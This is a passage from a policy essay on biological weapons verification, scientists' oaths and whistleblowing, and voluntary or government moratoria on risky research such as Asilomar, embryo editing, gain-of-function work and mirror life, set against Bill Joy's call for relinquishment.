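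Instead of the Protocol, the United States offered nine voluntary measures, most of which countries could adopt through their own laws. They included criminal penalties for possessing biological weapons, tighter control over dangerous germs, better monitoring of disease outbreaks, and an ethical code for scientists who work with pathogens. Some of this resembled Joy's proposal, and the code might build on the Hippocratic oath, according to Tucker. But Joy had wanted an oath to support inspections, and the administration was offering a code in place of them.

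Another of the nine measures would have extended a power of the UN Secretary-General. Since 1987 the Secretary-General has been able to send experts, without waiting for a vote, to investigate a credible report that someone has used chemical or biological weapons. In 1992, teams investigated claims of chemical attacks in Mozambique and Azerbaijan and found both false. But a country may refuse to let the experts in. In the early 1980s, UN teams could not reach a conclusion about Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan because the accused governments kept them away from the sites. The United States wanted BWC members to give up the right to refuse such investigations, and wanted the investigations to cover suspicious outbreaks of disease.

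Tucker thought it unrealistic to expect governments to give up that right without a binding treaty, which the administration had ruled out. He also objected that the Secretary-General would have to wait until someone had used a weapon, or at least until people had fallen ill, and thought it would be better to investigate the factory before that happened.

On the last day of the conference, the United States demanded an end to the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Many delegations would not accept any agreement that failed to preserve it, so Tóth suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from failing completely. When it resumed in 2002, the parties agreed only to hold annual discussions. In 2006 they set up a small office in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, which collects the annual declarations but has no power to question them.

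### The talks since 2022

Verification returned to the agenda at the review conference of December 2022, which set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. Compliance and verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group has 60 days of meetings over four years and must report to the next review conference, in 2027. It works by consensus, so any party can block a decision.

The group's members had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, fifty years after the treaty took effect. They began with less contentious subjects, such as a panel to advise on new science and a system for helping poorer countries with biotechnology. In December 2024 a plan to adopt these two mechanisms early, at a special conference, had wide support, but Russia objected that it went beyond the group's mandate. According to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), 39 countries, including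 the United States, disagreed in writing with Russia's interpretation. When the group met again in August 2025, it had a first draft text to work on, but this left out the two mechanisms, which the chairman was handling separately.

A month later, on 23 September, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". It was the first sign in 24 years that an American president might want verification. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the parties to stop analysing the details of the proposal and use the political opening.

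In *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026), the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders noted that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the initiative, and that the White House published no plan. The American delegation brought no working paper to the group's next session, in December. A week after that session opened, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the initiative to diplomats at a lunchtime side event. He quoted Nixon's renunciation speech and suggested that artificial intelligence could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor trade in relevant supplies, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to artificial intelligence. The presentation did not impress Zanders, who had attended the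 treaty's meetings for 29 years.

Some of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible. Software that compared import records with what hospitals and vaccine makers need might have flagged Iraq's 39 tonnes of growth medium years earlier. But the software would need those records, and a suspicious result would not settle anything unless someone had the right to visit the factory. Since 1972, the BWC has never required its parties to supply such records or allow such visits, and better analysis cannot replace those obligations.

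The December 2025 session ended without an agreed report. Guthrie (2025) thought that a finished report would have put considerable pressure on the annual meeting of the parties, due the following week, to act on it. That meeting lasted one day because Russia blocked its agenda. The working group scheduled three more sessions for 2026.

At the first of these, in February, CBW Events reported a clear consensus that the 2027 conference should set up another group, open to all parties, to work on compliance and verification. The delegates disagreed about its scope. The United States wanted it to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require countries to destroy any they have. Many others wanted a broader one, and some also wanted to verify compliance with Article X, which promises members access to biological technology for peaceful purposes. Those governments complain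 that rich countries use export controls to deny them equipment.

The delegates also argued over whether to keep the phrase "possible legally-binding measures", which they had agreed on in 2022. Some objected to the word "possible" because they thought no verification system works unless it is legally binding. Others thought that a binding core could have voluntary measures around it. In August, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". So 11 months after Trump's speech, his diplomats were still hesitant about the kind of verification that their predecessors had rejected in 2001.

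By the end of the August session, the delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, including almost all of the passages on what the new verification group might cover. That figure overstates the progress a little, because the agreement on each paragraph is provisional until everyone accepts the whole report. On the first day of the session, several governments refused to confirm passages that their own diplomats had already accepted in informal talks, which visibly annoyed the chairman. The hardest questions remained open, including export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes as deeply contested.

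The group's last session will run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic, but that without an agreement the whole process risked "imploding". If they agree, and the 2027 conference accepts their report, the new group will start discussing which verification methods the parties might use. Any inspections would have to come out of those discussions, at least 55 years after the treaty opened for signature.

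## Could an oath and a duty to report bind scientists?

Governments have been discussing how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention since 1991 and still have no inspectors. Joy thought that even inspectors would need help from scientists, so he asked for a code "resembling the Hippocratic oath" and for whistleblowers. He did not explain how these would help, but presumably he reasoned that an inspector spends only a few days in a laboratory and sees what the host has prepared, while the people who work there know what the equipment is for and which projects the company left out of its declaration. If enough of them had sworn to avoid work on weapons of mass destruction, some would refuse it and others would report it.

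Iraq offers some support for this, since its government admitted putting germs into weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But refusing and reporting are separate acts, and many people would do one but not the other. Joseph Rotblat, for example, resigned from Los Alamos in 1944 but obeyed an order not to tell his colleagues why.

### Bethe's appeal

Joy wrote that his proposed code would answer a call by the Los Alamos physicist Hans Bethe. In a statement for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, Bethe, then 88, said it was uncertain whether governments would agree to stop developing nuclear weapons, but individual scientists could influence the outcome "by withholding their skills". He asked scientists in all countries to stop work on further nuclear weapons and on other weapons of mass destruction, such as chemical and biological ones.

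The Federation of American Scientists, founded by atomic scientists in 1945, had never made such a request of other scientists in its 50 years, according to its *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995). Its president, Jeremy Stone, released Bethe's statement at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima on 25 July 1995. The Pugwash Council endorsed it, although Pugwash had never issued a similar appeal. Several observers remarked that scientists find it much easier to tell governments what to do than to tell their colleagues, because colleagues who disagree will feel accused.

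Nobody could enforce the appeal. All eight endorsers the Federation named were at least 67, so most had few working years left in which to withhold their skills. Six weeks after the appeal, France had the scientists it needed to begin a series of six nuclear tests in the South Pacific.

When Joy quoted Bethe's appeal, he left out the word "further". That changes the meaning, because Bethe did not object to all work on nuclear weapons. In a letter to President Clinton on 25 April 1997, which Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997) reproduces at length, Bethe fully supported the programme that kept existing American weapons in working order. He wanted the United States to declare that it was not developing new ones, and to stop paying for experiments, computer simulations "or even creative thought" meant to produce new categories of nuclear weapon.

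The request about creative thought comes closer to Joy's definition of relinquishment than anything in the 1995 appeal, but Joy mentions the letter only in a footnote. Bethe's reasoning was much like Meselson's about biological weapons. He argued that American laboratories were the most likely to invent new kinds of nuclear weapon and that other countries would eventually get them too, so it was logical for the United States not to pioneer them. Bethe was also asking the government to stop paying for the work, so he was no longer relying on individual conscience alone.

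Hans Bethe's own career suggests why such a pledge might be hard to keep. In 1950 he called the hydrogen bomb a "weapon of total annihilation", yet he went on to head the theoretical group working on it at Los Alamos. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) reports that he spent more than a year there between 1951 and 1953. He assumed that Soviet physicists would also find Teller and Ulam's design. In a classified account in 1954 he wrote that he still thought the bomb a calamity, but that he had cooperated to the best of his ability once the government decided to go ahead. He later said that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist". Bethe was a famous professor who could have stayed at Cornell, and a graduate who had signed a pledge at 22 would usually find it harder to refuse such work.

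### Rotblat's oath and the student pledge

Bethe had not mentioned an oath or whistleblowing. Rotblat (1995) added both in *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech*, where he quoted Bethe's statement in full, said that whistleblowing should become part of the scientist's ethos, and suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath. Joy combines the same elements in his paragraph on the subject. He does not mention Rotblat, but he may have taken the combination from him.

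Rotblat warned that whistleblowers might suffer badly for speaking out, and gave the example of Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who in 1986 gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear plant. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, more than half of which he spent in solitary confinement.

Four years later, in *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) proposed that students take a pledge when they receive a science degree. He recommended the wording used by the American student branch of Pugwash, whose signers promise not to use their education "for any purpose intended to harm human beings or the environment". He thought the pledge would rule out a career in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and would at least have symbolic value. For research itself he wanted a stronger check, in which national academies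 would set up committees of eminent scientists to examine proposed projects for long-term harm, starting with genetic engineering, much as hospital committees review research on patients.

Times Higher Education's *Rotblat pushes for an ethics oath* (1999) reported that scientists from around the world had contacted Rotblat and that he had held informal talks with members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy.

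Thousands of students signed the original pledge in the 1990s and 2000s, according to Student Pugwash USA's *The Pugwash Pledge*. The newer version takes more effort. Applicants spend eight to ten hours studying ethics and write an essay on how they will apply it, and reviewers return work that seems half-hearted. But signers may edit the pledge's text, and they decide for themselves what acting ethically means. The organisers may ask a year later whether the pledge changed anything, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

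Pugwash, the parent movement, would be an unlikely enforcer of an oath. People attend its meetings as individuals, and nobody may attribute their remarks to them, according to an obituary of Rotblat that Portside reprinted. Those rules would be useless for holding anyone to a promise, though they helped Pugwash provide the first links between Henry Kissinger and the North Vietnamese during the Vietnam War.

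### Codes for biologists

In 2006 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on the importance of codes of conduct, as the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since reminded them. China and Pakistan later proposed a code for biologists. In 2021 Tianjin University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States turned it into the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. They worked with a network of national science academies and kept in touch with the American and Chinese governments, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. Zhang (2021) sent the text to the United Nations in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

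Under the guidelines, scientists should know the law on biological weapons, consider at every stage how others might misuse their research, and weigh benefits against harm when they publish. Institutions should monitor the risks and train their staff. The ten headings include no instruction for scientists to refuse orders or report colleagues, and there is no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

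The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of academies, wants members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the Tianjin guidelines. Its *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* points to a similar code for chemists, the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which succeeded partly because the organisation that runs the Chemical Weapons Convention supported it. At the 2022 review conference, delegates from Brazil, Pakistan, the Philippines, Cuba and Russia spoke in favour of the Tianjin guidelines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *CHS experts attend BWC 9th Review Conference*. Russia could support them even if it has an offensive biological weapons programme, as the US State Department alleges, because they would not oblige it to change anything.

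The conference ended without endorsing the guidelines. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would have the parties "welcome" them as one useful model for voluntary use, but the group has not yet adopted a final report.

| Code or proposal | What it asks of scientists | Who adopted it | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe's appeal, 1995 | Stop work on further weapons of mass destruction | Federation of American Scientists, Pugwash Council | None |
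| Student Pugwash pledge | Avoid work intended to harm, and consider the ethics of one's work | Thousands of students | None after signing |
| Rotblat's ethics committees, 1999 | Submit projects to an academy's committee for review | Proposal only | Rotblat did not specify one |
| Tianjin guidelines, 2021 | Guard against misuse of biology | The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed them | None, unless a government or institution writes them into its own rules |

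### What binds a doctor

The Hippocratic oath carries no penalty of its own, but in most countries doctors need a licence to practise, which a medical board or council can take away. Britain's General Medical Council also requires doctors to speak up when a colleague may be putting patients at risk. Doctors owe their duty to particular patients, who can complain or sue, and whose injuries other people are likely to notice.

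An oath would be harder to enforce on researchers than on doctors. A molecular biologist or a programmer generally needs no personal licence, and a learned society that expels a member cannot stop that person from working. Governments do restrict who may handle certain dangerous germs, but these rules leave out most of biology and all of computing. Researchers also have no patients to report misconduct, and the victims of an engineered plague would be strangers who could not complain until it was too late.

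Even with these supports, many doctors do not report one another. In 2010 the medical journal JAMA published a survey of nearly 1,900 American doctors by Catherine DesRoches and colleagues. Of those who knew directly of an incompetent colleague at their workplace, a third had not reported that person.

Wouter Basson, the cardiologist who ran South Africa's Project Coast, held a medical licence and answered to a professional body. He argued that medical ethics did not apply because he had acted as a soldier and had no patients in the programme. In 2013, about twenty years after the programme closed, South Africa's medical council rejected this argument and found him guilty of unprofessional conduct. Court challenges then delayed any penalty for years. The council could at least try him, but nobody could have brought such a case against a chemist on his staff who had no medical licence.

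### Who reported the Soviet programme?

The Soviet biological programme is a good test of whether insiders will report what inspectors cannot see. Pasechnik disclosed Biopreparat in October 1989, about 15 years after it was founded, by contacting the British embassy during a business trip to Paris. Alibek left for the United States 17 years after he joined. Thousands of their colleagues said nothing to the outside world while the programme was running.

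Many of Biopreparat's employees probably believed they were making vaccines, so suppose that only a tenth of the 30,000 people Alibek counted knew its real purpose. Then 3,000 people kept the secret for 15 years before the first known disclosure to a foreign government, or one disclosure per 45,000 person-years. At that rate, a secret group of five would produce an informer about once every 9,000 years. The number who knew is a guess, and people in a freer country would surely report more often. Even so, the calculation points to a problem for Joy, because whistleblowers are most likely to expose large programmes and he was mostly worried about individuals and small groups.

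Soviet scientists had strong reasons to keep quiet. The KGB watched them, the work brought privileges, and many believed the Americans were doing the same thing. An oath might not have helped, because a government that runs a secret weapons programme can also write its scientists' oath. Alibek was a doctor by training, and since 1971 Soviet medical graduates had sworn an oath that included responsibility to the Soviet state.

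Pasechnik's report did not stop the programme either. No treaty organisation existed to act on it, so the British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev and kept it from the public. They first visited Soviet facilities more than a year later.

In September 1992 the chemist Vil Mirzayanov, still living in Russia, told a Moscow newspaper that the country had been developing new nerve agents while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The security service arrested him the following month, and prosecutors did not drop the case until 1994. Governments added the agents, known as Novichok, to the treaty's lists only in 2019, after an attack with one of them in the English city of Salisbury.

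Insiders have done better in the United States, where they could go to Congress. Physics World's *Nobel prize winner calls for ethics oath* reports a speaker's claim that the failure of the X-ray laser, a weapon meant to destroy missiles in flight, would never have become known if scientists had not told Congress. Those scientists were exposing false claims about a programme the public already knew about, which is easier than exposing a secret programme.

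### Would an oath change what scientists do?

An oath might be useful even if many people broke it. It would establish that weapons work needs justifying and help people who already have doubts. An employee who refuses an assignment alone may just look difficult, but one who cites a promise the whole profession has made has a better excuse. If enough people refused, a weapons programme would have trouble recruiting.

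In 1985 and 1986, about 6,500 American academic scientists and engineers pledged to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme. They included more than half the professors in the country's 20 leading physics departments. The pledge made the scientific doubts about the programme hard to ignore, but Congress kept funding the programme, and government laboratories and defence companies did most of the work. The programme's managers still received more research proposals from universities than they could fund.

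Refusal works best when the people who refuse are hard to replace, as the world's few fission experts were in 1939. If GNR technologies became as easy to use as Joy expected, each scientist's refusal would matter less.

It can also be hard to tell which work an oath forbids. Writing on the Nobel Prize website in 2002, Wolpert, a developmental biologist at University College London, criticised Rotblat's pledge. He wrote that biologists in the 1960s put nuclei from older frog cells into eggs to find out whether genes shut down permanently as an embryo develops. The cloned frogs were incidental, he argued, and the biologists could not have foreseen the later arguments about cloning. Wolpert also thought that scientists had no right to make ethical decisions for the public. In his view, their duty was to publish their findings and the possible applications, and elected representatives should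 decide how to use them.

The frog example is a weaker objection to Rotblat's pledge than Wolpert thought, because signers promise only to avoid purposes *intended* to harm, and the frog experiments had no such purpose. But limiting the pledge to intended harm makes it less useful to Joy, who feared accidents as well as attacks. A researcher who makes a virus more contagious to design a vaccine intends no harm and could sign honestly. Wolpert's alternative would suit Joy even less, because Joy wanted to keep dangerous methods from being published.

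People who agree on an oath may still disagree about what counts as harm. At the Hiroshima conference where Stone released Bethe's appeal, Rotblat apologised to the Japanese people for the atomic bombs and called their use unjustified. Stone objected that most scholars disagreed. Bethe believed that the bombs had saved Japanese lives by ending the war quickly. He and Rotblat both wanted scientists to stop building such weapons, but Bethe could have sworn in 1945 to do no harm and stayed at Los Alamos without breaking his oath.

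### Protection for employees of AI companies

Employers can dismiss people who refuse work and use confidentiality agreements to silence them. Joy asked scientists to accept these risks. Legislators have recently tried to reduce them for people working in artificial intelligence, which Joy counted as part of robotics.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger, or using contracts to stop them. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could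 contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

These provisions cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains a model but has no such responsibility must rely on older Californian law, which protects employees who report legal violations. Neither does much to protect employees who go to a newspaper. The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover violations of the AI Act from August 2026. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers throughout the United States.

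These measures all give employees a right to report, and none imposes the duty that Joy wanted. They do specify whom a whistleblower should tell, which his essay left open. But a company may lawfully do research that Joy would have wanted people to relinquish, and an employee who thinks that research should stop has nothing to report under these measures unless it creates a danger of the kind the law describes.

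### Making weapons work a crime

Meselson proposed a treaty that would impose criminal penalties on individuals, whereas Rotblat had relied on a promise. Meselson drafted it with Julian Robinson of the University of Sussex, with advice from Philip Heymann of Harvard Law School and other legal experts. It would cover anyone who ordered or directed work on biological or chemical weapons, or knowingly gave substantial help.

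The model was a group of treaties against crimes such as hijacking, hostage-taking and torture, which apply even if the crime took place elsewhere and the suspect is a foreigner. Meselson pointed to the case of Augusto Pinochet, the former Chilean dictator. Britain's highest court had recently ruled that he could be extradited to Spain under the torture convention. A weapons scientist would face a similar risk whenever he travelled abroad.

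The draft convention avoids several weaknesses of an oath. It would apply to people who had never taken one, a court would decide whether they had broken it, and an employee could refuse an order on the grounds that obeying would be a crime. The general purpose criterion would separate weapons work from medicine, as it does in the existing treaties. That would leave much dangerous research lawful, so the convention could not enforce relinquishment as Joy defined it.

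The draft needed a government to propose it at the United Nations, and it has not become a treaty, but governments have adopted parts of the idea. In 2004 the Security Council required all states to outlaw work on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons by terrorists and other private groups, though this does not cover scientists who work for their own governments. In 2017 the members of the International Criminal Court agreed to make using biological weapons a war crime, but not developing them.

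Criminal liability could also discourage the disclosures on which Joy's scheme depends. The people who know most about a secret programme have usually helped to run it, so they would have to confess to a serious crime to report it. If Meselson's convention had been in force in 1992, Alibek would have needed a promise of immunity before he could safely tell the Americans what he had done.

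## Have scientists ever given up a line of civilian research?

All the precedents Joy cited concerned weapons, but most of the work he wanted people to relinquish was civilian, done in the hope of curing diseases, improving crops or making money. Biologists had halted such research 26 years before his essay, and scientists and governments have done so several times since. These cases test his proposal more directly than his precedents on bombs and germ weapons do.

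### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making recombinant DNA, and to copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he dropped the experiment. Two years later, according to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists were requesting plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry genes into bacteria, to do what he had given up.

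In April 1974 Berg met a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson and David Baltimore. They wrote a letter, which Science published that July, asking scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to contain them. One type might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria.

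The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause in some recombinant DNA experiments as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". (The fission physicists of 1940 had stopped publishing but continued their research.) It is plausible that all open laboratories complied, but nobody could have checked the secret ones, and the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat at about this time to use the same methods for weapons.

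About 150 scientists, along with some lawyers, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that most of the work should resume, behind barriers that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Some barriers were physical, such as airlocks and filtered air, and others were biological, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, including copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits because no existing barrier seemed good enough.

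The conference therefore ended a general halt after seven months and replaced it with graded rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. Companies could ignore them, though most said they would comply. Over the next few years the experiments did no detectable harm, and the NIH relaxed most of the rules. In August 2026 the NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research.

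Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising work on their own initiative, before any accident, but those involved stopped in order to find out how to continue. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) reports that a 1974 experiment that moved animal genes into bacteria both worried scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. Bacteria were making human insulin for sale by 1982. If Berg's group had asked for relinquishment instead of a delay, it would have been asking people to give up that insulin and the golden rice that Joy admired.

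The organisers also kept deliberate misuse off the agenda. A weakened strain of bacteria protects people against a careless researcher, but a hostile one can use a stronger strain.

### Editing the genes of future children

In 2012 biologists showed that CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses, could cut DNA at a chosen place. This soon made it cheap to edit the genes of an embryo, and any child born from that embryo could pass the changes on. In October 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee advised against genome changes that descendants would inherit, warning that they would "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). That December an international summit in Washington called it irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed on the purpose.

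The summit's statement had no legal force. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. A few foreign scientists had known beforehand. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, objected by email when He told him of the pregnancy, but did not make the pregnancy public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

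The births made other scientists want a firmer rule, and in March 2019 a group that included Berg called for a global moratorium. A World Health Organization committee advised that it would be irresponsible "at this time" for anyone to go ahead, and the Center for Genetics and Society asked in *WHO Asserts Leadership on Human Genome Editing* why the committee had not endorsed a moratorium outright. National laws have done more, and a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and none expressly permitted them. Since 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the drug regulator from considering any application.

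As far as people outside the field can tell, the restraint has held since He's conviction, but it faces commercial pressure. In May 2025 three associations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year American start-ups were openly raising money to develop embryo editing. No worldwide treaty forbids embryo editing, so a company could look for a country with no law against it.

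Scientists have given up only one use of embryo editing, starting a pregnancy. Several countries allow laboratories to edit embryos that will never become children, so the knowledge needed for a pregnancy keeps improving. He Jiankui, who edited embryos that were carried to birth, is the kind of person Joy hoped to stop by limiting knowledge itself.

### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

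In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in the United States and Japan, each altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Experiments that give a microbe a new ability are called *gain-of-function* research. Supporters argue that such experiments reveal which natural strains to watch, while critics fear that an altered virus will escape.

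In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in the experiments. It lasted a year, with nobody to enforce it, and they ended it once they judged that governments had had time to review their rules. Meanwhile an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work, but it later reversed itself, and both papers were published in full.

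The American government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in its own laboratories. It stopped paying for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause stopped 21 projects at first, but the NIH later exempted ten. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and had a panel review risky proposals one at a time. About a year later, it again approved the bird flu work that had started the argument.

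In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Reason (2025) reported that within two days the NIH said it would not consider new grants for such work. The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than a year. The policy (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July.

The new policy comes closer than Joy's essay to specifying which knowledge people should leave alone. It forbids federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results. These include making a microbe more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or treatment, changing the range of hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The government would therefore no longer pay anyone to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Joy and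 Kurzweil had wanted to keep unpublished.

Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the ban, and a new review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. Anyone whose work unexpectedly produces a forbidden result must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their federal grants and the right to apply for more for up to five years. Joy's oath included no duty to report, though this one mainly covers a scientist's own project.

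Most of the objections are to the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be both too lax and too strict, according to the Chinese site Huxiu. The same report says that 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of gain-of-function work, thought that leaving borderline cases to reviewers was a strength, because no list could anticipate everything biologists will try (Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Lipsitch's complaint is more practical, since before applying, researchers have to decide whether the policy covers their work.

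The ban also does not cover privately funded research, and officials concede in a footnote that covering it would take a new law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, federal rules mostly do not restrict such work unless it involves certain listed germs and toxins. Purely computational research is exempt too, unless it involves a country or institution on a list of concern, so a scientist may design a dangerous virus on a computer but may not use federal money to make it. Joy predicted in 2000 that biologists would do much of their genetic engineering on computers. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

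### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars, including those in DNA. A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made one. A few synthetic biologists, who try to build living systems from parts, had made creating one a long-term goal, partly out of curiosity and partly because mirror cells could produce mirror molecules for use as drugs.

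In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published an article in Science arguing that nobody should build mirror bacteria, along with a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that several of them had previously aimed to create such bacteria and that their own analysis changed their minds. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of them. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, members of the group wrote that calling for a ban "is not something that we do often or lightly".

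Two of the 38 set out the argument in Think Global Health in 2025. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and experiments suggest that they recognise mirror molecules poorly. For example, immune cells cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces to trigger an immune response, but the enzymes that cut them fit only the natural form. A mirror bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections in an unusually wide range of animals, and possibly plants. Outdoors, the viruses and amoebae that limit ordinary bacteria would probably have trouble attacking it. A population in soil or water could keep infecting people and animals indefinitely, and each infection would give the bacteria another chance to evolve.

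The bacterium would start with a disadvantage, because much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The group thinks the bacterium could still live on nutrients that have no handedness, or that someone could engineer it to use natural sugars.

A laboratory might make the bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, much as the Asilomar scientists relied on weakened strains. The two authors accept that this could prevent accidents, but they say that someone with moderate training in molecular biology could remove the safeguard once any mirror bacterium existed. This is very close to Joy's premise, since the danger would come from something that reproduces, and making the first one would be the hardest step.

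#### The objections

Ting Zhu, of Westlake University in China, has spent years building mirror molecules and set out the main objections in Nature in September 2025. Zhu (2025) thinks mirror life is much too far away to justify restricting research now. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. It has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins, and is still years from finishing. A bacterium needs hundreds or thousands of different components in the right places, and nobody has yet assembled a cell that can reproduce, even a natural one, from parts taken out of living cells.

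He also doubts that the danger is as clear as the Science group suggests. The complex sugars on a bacterium's surface do not all have the same handedness in nature, so an immune system might notice a mirror bacterium more readily than a single mirror protein. According to the news site KZ24, British government advisers have also raised the possibility that reversed molecules might make it harder for the bacterium to infect cells at all. These doubts are reasonable, because every experiment so far has used molecules, not organisms. But nobody can settle them completely without making the organism, which should not be done if the Science group is right.

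The benefits Zhu lists come mostly from mirror molecules. Mirror drugs last longer in the body because natural enzymes cannot easily break them down, and mirror enzymes might digest plastic waste without decaying quickly. The Science group agrees that work on such molecules should continue. Adamala, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, does not think pursuing mirror life itself is worth the risk, and Zhu does not argue that anyone needs a living mirror cell.

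So the two sides mainly disagree about the steps in between, above all the ribosome. Zhu says a mirror ribosome would drastically speed up drug discovery by making mirror peptides in quantity. It would also be a central part of any mirror cell. According to a passage Tianjin University published about the group's recommendations, even research on defences should not create mirror life or its "essential precursors". If a mirror ribosome counts as one, the recommendation would rule out Zhu's own project.

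Zhu proposes a checkpoint instead. Governments would wait to write rules until someone assembled a natural cell able to reproduce, because a mirror version would be so much harder to make that there would still be time. The weakness of this plan is that the time left would depend on what else laboratories had built by then. If they already had a working mirror ribosome, they could use it to make many mirror proteins instead of synthesising each one chemically, though Zhu expects his version to make only small ones. His research would therefore shorten the warning time that his policy relies on. Joy had feared that the last step to a self-replicating technology might be small and sudden.

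Zhu compares a moratorium on mirror research to banning gene cloning long before anyone had used it to make insulin. The comparison is a good argument against a permanent ban on the field, but biologists halted some cloning experiments in 1974, and scientists still later used cloning to make insulin.

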